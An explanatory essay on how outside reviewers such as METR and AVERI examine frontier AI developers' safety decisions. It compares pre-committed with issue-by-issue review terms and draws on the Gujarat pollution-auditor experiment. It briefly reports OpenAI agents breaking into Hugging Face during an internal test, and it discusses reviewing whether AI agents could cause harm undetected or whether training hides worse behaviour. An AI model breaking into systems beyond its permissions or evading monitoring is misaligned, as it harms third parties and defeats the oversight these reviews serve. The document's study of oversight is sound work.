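# Pre-committed and issue-by-issue external review of frontier AI developers' safety decisions

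## What outside reviewers examine, and which terms can be fixed in advance

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, worked at the AI company Anthropic under two agreements. The first let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report, and the second let it remove only information in a few narrow categories defined beforehand. The news site Infobae reported the first in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and the second in *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

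Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Each company decides for itself whether to train, internally use, release, restrict or pause a model, and whether to declare that the model has crossed a risk threshold. Much of the evidence behind these safety decisions stays inside the company, but developers increasingly let evaluators (outside bodies that test models or examine safety practices) see part of it. What the public then learns depends a good deal on the terms that the developer and evaluator agree on, including redaction.

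METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California, and has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. Donations fund it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It takes no compensation for its evaluations, though the companies have given it model access and tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. In its early work, METR piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic and OpenAI and saw a need for formal arrangements and access commitments, according to its website as quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR also has some stake in the documents it now reviews because it introduced the idea of a published frontier safety policy in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

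### Who decides, and what they publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies and found that executives typically have final authority over safety decisions. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends next steps. Leadership then decides, and may do so without the committee, but the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the underlying reports. Outside evaluators had no vote in either company's procedure.

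A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and promises stronger protections for any model that reaches it. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and it requires safeguards before releasing such a model. METR counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025. All 12 included safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development.

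Frameworks are general and forward-looking. A system card (or model card) accompanies one model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument about how much risk the developer's models pose and why the developer judges that risk acceptable. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's second risk report, which is 186 pages long, covers February to July 2026 and examines four threat models (accounts of how serious harm could happen). KSL reported that Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read alongside the public one. So an outside reviewer of "the risk report" may be working from a fuller text than anyone else can check.

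### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing conduct

In its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorted outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking work the developer has already done. An assessor can replicate a test by rerunning it with the same prompts and scoring, usually choosing tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. An assessor can also review the methodology without running anything, and ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. In the broadest form, which the Forum calls holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe and looks for weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger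 as evidence that there is none.

Robustness means that assessors choose their own methods, including trying to get around a model's safeguards as an attacker would. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and the Forum describes this work as less about evaluating the developer's claims.

Outside reviewers either run the model themselves, as in replication and robustness work, or read what the developer wrote about it, as in methodology and holistic review. METR (2026) did the second in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from this source was very low. That conclusion leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

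Auditing is a third activity, which the Forum's report expressly excludes, along with assessments of regulatory compliance. An audit checks a developer's conduct against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion. If the standard is the developer's own safety framework, the audit is a compliance review. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised such a review roughly once a year, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the policy limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could have confirmed that every step was followed without checking whether the steps kept the risk down. More ambitious audits have been proposed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the work of AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. In its founding framework, AVERI defines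 four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

These activities catch different faults. A test can show that a model is more capable than its developer believed, but not whether the company will act on the result. Reading an argument can expose a gap in the reasoning, but the reader depends on documents that, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, describe how safeguards are meant to work, not how they work in practice. Audits examine what the company does, but they are only as demanding as the standard they use, and a developer that writes its own standard can make it easy to meet.

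### The seven terms of review

For any activity, the developer and evaluator have to settle the same seven terms, even if they settle some only by leaving them unstated. Most of the examples in the table below come from Anthropic's arrangements in October 2026, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Term | What it settles | Example | Source |
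|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or date that starts a review | G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises an external audit every year | Stelling and colleagues |
| Scope | The question or material under review | The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | NDTV |
| Access | The models, documents, systems and staff open to the reviewer | METR's six staff inside Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | NDTV |
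| Choice of reviewer | Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organisations that review them | NDTV |
| Payment | Who bears the cost, in money or in kind | METR takes no fee for risk assessments but receives access and tokens | METR |
| Publication | What the reviewer may publish, when, and what the developer may remove | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes | NDTV |
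| Consequence | What the developer must do with the findings | Assessors make recommendations that can inform the developer's decision | Frontier Model Forum |

The usefulness of an external review depends heavily on access, and a broad right to publish adds little if the evaluator saw nothing important. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, and that each of these limits can reduce an evaluation's rigour and the confidence it deserves.

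The reverse also happens and is harder to solve. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. An evaluator with deep access will therefore tend to know things it cannot publish. For this reason, publication terms vary in how much control they give the developer. A developer may hold a veto over the whole text or only a right to redact information from the published report, and that right can be broad or confined to a list. The evaluator may or may not be free to say publicly that information was redacted and whether the redactions were justified.

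Consequence is usually the emptiest of the seven. In the Forum's account a good assessment helps the developer decide, and the developer still decides.

### Pre-committed and issue-by-issue review

A review is pre-committed when the parties fix its trigger, scope and terms before the decision it will examine is known. It is issue-by-issue when they agree to it for one model, report or incident that has already come up. G42's yearly audit has a pre-committed trigger because it is due every year, whether or not the company wants it. In an issue-by-issue review, a developer with a model nearly ready for release might invite an evaluator for a few weeks, negotiate what it can see, and discuss publication after the results are in.

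Most arrangements fix some terms in advance and leave others open. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of safeguards but does not fix what triggers it. The testing is to happen only if OpenAI deems it necessary and good third-party testing is available. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice across its member firms, which engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. There are decent reasons for this discretion, since a model far below any dangerous threshold may not justify weeks of an expert's time, and few organisations can do the work at all. But it also lets the company under review choose when the review happens.

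SecureBio's present scope and its need for approval are settled, but Anthropic has said that it will consider wider access and publication rights after the current review. Anthropic will therefore have read SecureBio's findings before it decides on those future terms. This need not bias anyone's judgement, but it creates a pressure that fixing the terms at the outset would remove.

Some terms are too vague to fix access in advance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what this means in practice. Developers and evaluators therefore have to argue over access again at each review. Developers can also rewrite clearer terms. In February 2025, a draft framework from xAI, the maker of the Grok models, committed the company to external testing of its safeguards.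 By August, xAI had removed that commitment and wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, as Stelling and colleagues document. A commitment that the developer can revise alone is weaker than one written into a contract with the evaluator.

A term fixed in advance can still be bad for the reviewer. For example, a contract might give the developer, before any work begins, the right to redact whatever is not already public. The developer can then decide line by line, with the finished draft in front of it, what everyone else will read. A list of redactable categories removes most of that discretion, provided the categories are narrow enough to leave some non-public material outside them. METR's two agreements with Anthropic differ in practice between these two kinds of term.

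### What the published frameworks promised

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI gives the most detailed baseline for how much outside review developers had committed to in advance by the end of 2025. Twelve companies had kept a promise, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish a framework. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

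The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They were low partly because the study used a standard that it calls aspirational. The individual criteria are more informative here than the totals.

On independent oversight, the median company scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored 0% for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for risk. Companies did a little better on external audit. G42 (90%) and Anthropic (75%) firmly committed to outside compliance reviews, and OpenAI (50%) committed to outside checks on security and safeguards. In the other companies' policies, the researchers mostly found phrases such as "as deemed appropriate", or promises limited to security.

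The companies had written more about how they reach a release decision, and ten of the 12 scored 50% or higher for defined go/no-go protocols. But none scored above 50% for a clear commitment to stop development if its safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for instance, said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. An auditor would struggle to find a breach of clauses worded like these, because almost any decision would satisfy them.

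The missing provisions already exist at other companies. A company that had adopted the best provision found at any of the 12 companies for each governance criterion would have scored 75% in that dimension, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues qualify that figure by noting that companies further from the frontier may be able to promise more because they face less pressure to deliver. G42 scored highest for external audit, and the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

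The scores also describe documents rather than behaviour, so a company would score well with a detailed policy that it ignored, and badly with a thin policy despite sound internal practice. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

All 12 companies scored 0% for committing to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A developer can still grant that freedom in a separate contract. Anthropic partly did so with METR in October 2026, when it gave up any veto over publication but kept the right to redact material in the listed categories.

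## Why it could matter when the terms are agreed

A developer usually knows more than its reviewer about where a safety decision is weak, and during a review it also learns what the reviewer has found. The main reason to agree terms before the work starts is to keep the developer from using that knowledge to negotiate them. But the reviewer also learns during the review and may discover halfway through that it agreed to examine the wrong things, which is a reason to agree terms later.

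### What a developer can do while the terms are open

Without a prior commitment, a developer can commission reviews only on questions where it expects favourable findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list this as a weakness of ad hoc reviews, since developers may agree to them more readily when they expect a good result than when scrutiny is most needed. Developers can also choose a sympathetic reviewer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns of this and proposes early access for a group of auditors that the developer did not select. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that auditors should be paid from a central fund. Even if reviewers are honest and every published finding is accurate, the findings together can give a false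 picture because nobody outside the company saw the awkward questions.

Access is harder to negotiate once a review has started. Suppose an evaluator notices something odd in a log and asks for the full transcripts. The developer can read them first and, if they are embarrassing, refuse on security grounds. Outsiders cannot easily tell that refusal from a genuine one. Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing access rights beforehand reduces this risk. Under their proposal, the developer would grant each request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. A developer could still invent a reason, but the evaluator would then have something concrete to dispute.

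METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude show how weak an evaluator's position can be without such rights. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, no one formally expected the findings to inform deployment decisions either.

A critical reviewer may also lose the next contract, which gives reviewers who depend on a developer for future work a reason to soften their criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment not depend on an audit's results, but a developer can pay a critical auditor in full and hire someone else next time. An evaluator that works for free, as METR does, still depends on the developer for access to its models. A commitment can remove the threat only if it covers several reviews or lets someone other than the developer decide on renewal.

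Early agreement has a more practical benefit after an accident, because evaluators who already have access rights and know the developer's systems can start investigating while the evidence is fresh, without first negotiating a contract.

Some early agreements, however, lose the advantage of settling terms in advance by giving the developer broad redaction rights. Charnock and colleagues describe a stronger term, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings altogether, as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. They think such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part.

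### What a fixed agreement can miss

Terms fixed now have to rely on immature methods. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, refers to AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Risks also move outside the scope agreed earlier. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, so a contract based on that practice would naturally make a planned release the trigger for review. A model intended only for internal use might then never be reviewed. Yet models can cause harm without being released, as when OpenAI agents running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

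The access a reviewer will need is just as hard to predict. After working inside Anthropic, METR reported that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so it probably could not have listed in advance everything it would need to see.

Reviewers are scarce, and many people with the right expertise hold equity in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards creates conflicts of interest. Having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest, but *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that the extra bureaucracy would cause delays and limit the supply of audits. A promise to review everything might therefore produce many shallow reviews.

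Fixed checks can also become a formality. A predictable date gives a developer time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. Employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, which *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists as a significant limitation. A clean annual certificate could then mislead people who would otherwise have stayed sceptical.

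Finally, developers still volunteer for much of this scrutiny. Ad hoc reviews are relatively easy to set up because neither side has to commit to a programme, which makes them useful for trying out new methods and building trust. If a developer would refuse stricter terms, an ad hoc review may be the best one available.

These objections mainly concern trigger, scope and access, which require the parties to predict what will matter. They are much weaker against settling publication, payment and renewal early. An evaluator does not need to foresee next year's risks to agree today that the developer cannot delete a finding because it is unfavourable. For the terms that do require prediction, the parties can fix a procedure and leave the details open. They might agree on a process for requesting more access, or a list of events that oblige the developer to notify the evaluator. Many of those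 events will be visible only inside the company, so the evaluator has to trust the company to report them.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a developer makes 100 safety decisions, of which 20 are unsafe, and its private judgement is right for 80% of the safe decisions and 80% of the unsafe ones. It doubts 16 of the 20 unsafe decisions and thinks the other four are safe. Of the 80 safe decisions, it thinks 64 are safe and doubts 16. In total, it thinks 68 decisions are safe and doubts 32.

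A thorough reviewer catches 75% of the unsafe decisions it examines and raises no false alarms. If it reviews all 100 decisions, it catches 15 of the 20 unsafe ones. If the developer submits only the 68 that it thinks are safe, the reviewer sees four unsafe decisions and catches three. The other 17 are not caught, because the reviewer misses one and never sees 16. Of the 68 published reviews, 65 are favourable, and 64 of those are correct. A reader who checked every review would find only one error, although half of the 32 unreviewed decisions are unsafe.

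Selection does more damage when the developer knows its own weak points better. If the developer's judgement were no better than a coin toss, it would submit 50 decisions, ten of them unsafe, and the reviewer would catch 7.5 of those on average. If the developer's judgement were right 90% of the time, the reviewer would catch only 1.5.

The example also assumes that the developer goes ahead with decisions it doubts, perhaps because a competitor is close behind, and that it reverses any decision the reviewer catches. If a cautious developer dropped all 32 doubtful decisions instead, only one unsafe decision would remain after the review, though the developer would also have given up 16 safe ones. Reviewing the remaining 68 would be sensible for that developer.

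Now suppose reviewers only have time to review all 100 decisions thinly or 20 thoroughly. Thin reviews would catch 30% of the unsafe decisions, which is six. Half of the 32 decisions that the developer doubts are unsafe, so thorough reviews of 20 chosen at random from those 32 would examine ten unsafe decisions on average and catch 7.5.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Unsafe decisions caught | Unsafe decisions left standing | Favourable reviews |
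|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, all decisions | 100 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| Thorough, only those the developer thinks safe | 68 | 3 | 17 | 65 |
| Thin, all decisions | 100 | 6 | 14 | 94 |
| Thorough, 20 that the developer doubts | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Thorough, 20 picked at random from all 100 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Thorough, 20 that the developer thinks safe | 20 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The advantage of targeting is fairly fragile. Thin coverage would do better if it caught more than 37.5% of unsafe decisions, or if the developer's judgement were right less than about 73% of the time. More importantly, the reviewer has to find out which decisions the developer doubts. If the developer chose which 20 decisions were reviewed, it could pick only ones it trusted, and the reviewers would then catch fewer than one unsafe decision on average.

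Flexibility therefore helps if the reviewer can use it and knows where to look, but it is harmful when the developer uses it to protect itself. A developer could commit in advance to letting the reviewer choose what to examine after interviewing staff and reading internal assessments. But if reviewers focus on decisions that employees questioned in writing, employees have a reason to stop writing their doubts down. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern, that staff might move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot observe.

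Environmental inspections provide some field evidence on targeting. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose its own targets, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information was poor. This supports leaving the choice of target open, but in this case the regulator chose and the plants had no say.

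### The Gujarat auditor experiment

In a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, the same economists tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor, hired and paid by the plant, visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and the regulator in a standard format. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, despite safeguards such as recertifying auditors every two years and limiting them to three consecutive years at one plant. Plants reported paying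 about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received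 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants over the limit, but back-checks found 59% over it. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit, where they looked compliant without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole effect. However, auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

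The treated plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research centre the economists are affiliated with, puts the reduction at 28%. Water pollution fell clearly, but the estimated fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few very dirty control plants raised the overall estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly.

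The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was over the limit by less than half.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen and paid at the same time, and also added a check on their work. The researchers could not separate the effects of these changes experimentally, and they doubt that some would have worked alone. For instance, central payment would do little if plants could still shop for lenient auditors. The pollution levels that treated auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped.

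Both groups had the same annual trigger and scope, which the rules had fixed years earlier. The old system was therefore pre-committed in those respects, yet its auditors still misreported on a large scale. The experiment is strong evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor, but it provides much less evidence about timing, because the researchers never compared terms agreed early with terms agreed late.

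Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015. The non-profit 3ie, which supported the study, attributes the reform partly to local conditions, including a history of court-monitored regulation, citizen activism and broad agreement that the old system had failed.

### Why the result may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. For AI, the largest difficulty is measurement. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same outlet again. The researchers could therefore tell how far off each auditor was and pay them accordingly. Reviewers must judge whether a risk report supports its conclusion, and two competent reviewers may disagree with no measurement to settle it. A bonus for matching a second reviewer could reward conventional opinions.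 Rerunning a capability test is closer to a back-check, but it can confirm only the score and doesn't show whether the test measures anything dangerous.

Gujarat also had far more auditors to choose from. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. There are only a few qualified AI evaluators, and some are specialists, so random assignment might often select one without the right expertise. Evaluators also need longer to understand an AI system than auditors need to understand a factory's outlets. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better when auditors must do a lot of initial work to get to know a client. That would suit evaluators who work inside a developer, though long assignments also give them time to form close relationships with its staff.

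The motives for misreporting may also differ. Gujarat's auditors competed for fees and could fabricate readings cheaply, whereas METR depends on donations and its reputation. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American experience suggests reputation does not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

Even truthful reviews might change little unless someone acts on them. The most polluting plants in Gujarat cut their pollution under a regulator that could disconnect their electricity. AI developers, by contrast, usually decide for themselves how to respond to a critical review.

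## Designs proposed for standing review

When Anthropic and G42 first promised outside reviews of whether they followed their safety frameworks, little practical guidance existed on how to conduct them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, which Aidan Homewood of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote with 13 co-authors in 2025, breaks the task into six questions and gives three possible answers to each.

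| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| What can the reviewer examine? | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also process documents and internal reports, plus staff interviews | Also internal messages, daily work, system logs and the models |
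| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | The public learns that a review took place | The public learns the overall result, and key stakeholders get a summary | The public gets a summary, and key stakeholders get detailed results |
| Does noncompliance delay anything? | No | Yes, until the company complies in a few key areas | Yes, until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
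| When does the review happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

These questions cover every term of review except payment. The paper assumes that the company hires and pays the reviewer, and it treats the fee as a cost to keep down.

### Checking a company against its own promises

The paper rates the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling sensitive information, but low for AI expertise. Evaluators such as METR know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper came out. The paper therefore suggests pairing the two, for instance by having the accounting firm lead the review and hire the evaluator as a subcontractor. This is more expensive to set up, and it can be unclear who is responsible if the team misses something.

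Judging compliance is difficult because frameworks contain many vague promises. A reviewer can grade each promise as written, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can translate its promises into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can check. Suppose a framework requires the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe, to stay accurate after release. The controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threat model every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and marks each one yes or no. The results are clearer, but a company could carry out every control and still have an inaccurate safety case.

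The most useful part of the design is probably its advance commitment to consequences. Before the review starts, the company would name the key areas in which it must comply and the actions it will delay if it does not, such as releasing a model or using it internally. However, the design also allows the company to count only the findings it agrees with, which restores much of the discretion that the commitment removed. A stricter version could let the reviewer or the board decide whether a finding stands.

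A company that chose only the minimalist options would get a review of little value to outsiders. Accountants with limited knowledge of AI would read board minutes at a time that suited the company, and the public would learn only that they had done so. The paper defends the simpler options on the grounds that they are feasible for a first review and that companies can do more as they gain experience. This seems reasonable if the company discloses which of the three versions it commissioned, since it could truthfully call any of them a "third-party compliance review".

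The paper also discusses the drawbacks of compliance reviews and suggests remedies. Reviewers would see security details that could help a thief. A study the paper cites counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure is not specific to reviewers. To limit this risk, companies can log which files reviewers open, keep sensitive documents in a reading room and divide access among the review team. Banks and cloud providers already use outside security reviewers, who also find weaknesses that the company can fix. Reviews also take money and staff time. A company can reduce both by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by checking its own compliance first, but small developers may still struggle to afford reviews.

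A reviewer may also reach the wrong verdict, especially if it wants to keep a large client. The paper recommends giving reviewers enough information and choosing ones that do not sell the company other services. For vague commitments, it suggests that companies replace optional clauses with conditions, such as stating when they must consult outside experts rather than that they "may". Reviewers could also report that they cannot determine whether the company complied. Such reporting looks more dependable because it does not require the company to tighten its own rules, but it works only if the public can read the finding.

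Self-censorship is harder to fix. Employees may fear retaliation or breaching confidentiality agreements, and they may benefit financially when a model is released. What they tell a reviewer could also become evidence in court that the company knew about a danger. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protections should help, but the employer sets up most of these, and employees have to trust it to honour them.

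### Levels of assurance

A compliance review does not assess whether a company's safety framework is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding framework, would have auditors judge a company against its own policies, regulation and the best practice in the industry, so that a weak policy would not make an audit easy to pass. Audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would examine misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Five of the compliance paper's 14 authors, including Brundage and METR's Michael Chen, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers' agreement on many points is not independent support.

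Under one proposed design, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. They would monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held.

The framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies in the auditor's conclusion. The levels do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company is dangerous. The paper describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

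| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. The model through an external interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A three-week test found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
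| 2: moderate | Months. Partial access to model internals, full safety cases, decision records, past incidents and staff | The company's capability tests are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years. Full access to models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware, and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
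| 4: very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independently chosen audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. A reader learns that a competent outsider found no glaring problem in one system, a conclusion that soon goes out of date. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare written procedures with what staff describe. These checks should reveal carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but auditors still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

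Level 3 is meant to catch most concealment, though a very sceptical reader would still not rely on it when the stakes are extremely high. Level 4 is for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

In January 2026, the framework recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026 with some investment, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's arrangement inside Anthropic in October 2026 resembles level 2 in some ways, but it could not meet the level 3 standard because it excludes model architecture.

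The rules on independence also become stricter with each level. Level 2 auditors would disclose their terms of engagement, avoid depending on one client for income, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would read the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Their boards would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The framework relies partly on customers to encourage companies to take part, and recommends that governments require audits for the AI they buy.

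Developers may refuse to give outsiders this much access, because a leak could expose valuable secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. AVERI and Google DeepMind tried to solve both problems in a pilot audit of Google's Gemini, which MINT Research described in August 2026. Both sides first approved the code that would run the test, with a hardware check to confirm it. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model then entered a protected computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never had the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The technique makes some kinds of access safer, but it does not settle what the public may learn. AVERI reported its findings to Google confidentially, and no safety score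 for Gemini was published.

### Open conclusions and open evidence

METR addressed publication more directly in its terms of 14 October 2026. According to a Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and accept openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews address self-censorship by letting employees speak without a manager present, although an employee may still be identifiable if no one else knows a particular fact. Prompt publication matters because developers replace models quickly, so a delayed warning may concern a model the company no longer uses.

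METR proposes a narrower scope than AVERI, concentrating on the risk that people lose control of AI systems and on evidence from inside the developer. On alignment, it would study the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. On control, it would ask whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm undetected. It would also examine how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR is offering to do this work itself, without pay, so the developer's main choice is whether to accept METR as the reviewer. The review is intended to leave the public better informed, and the developer would still make the safety decision.

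A reviewer may be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them, as with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the terms. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could tell that something important was missing but could not check METR's reasoning.

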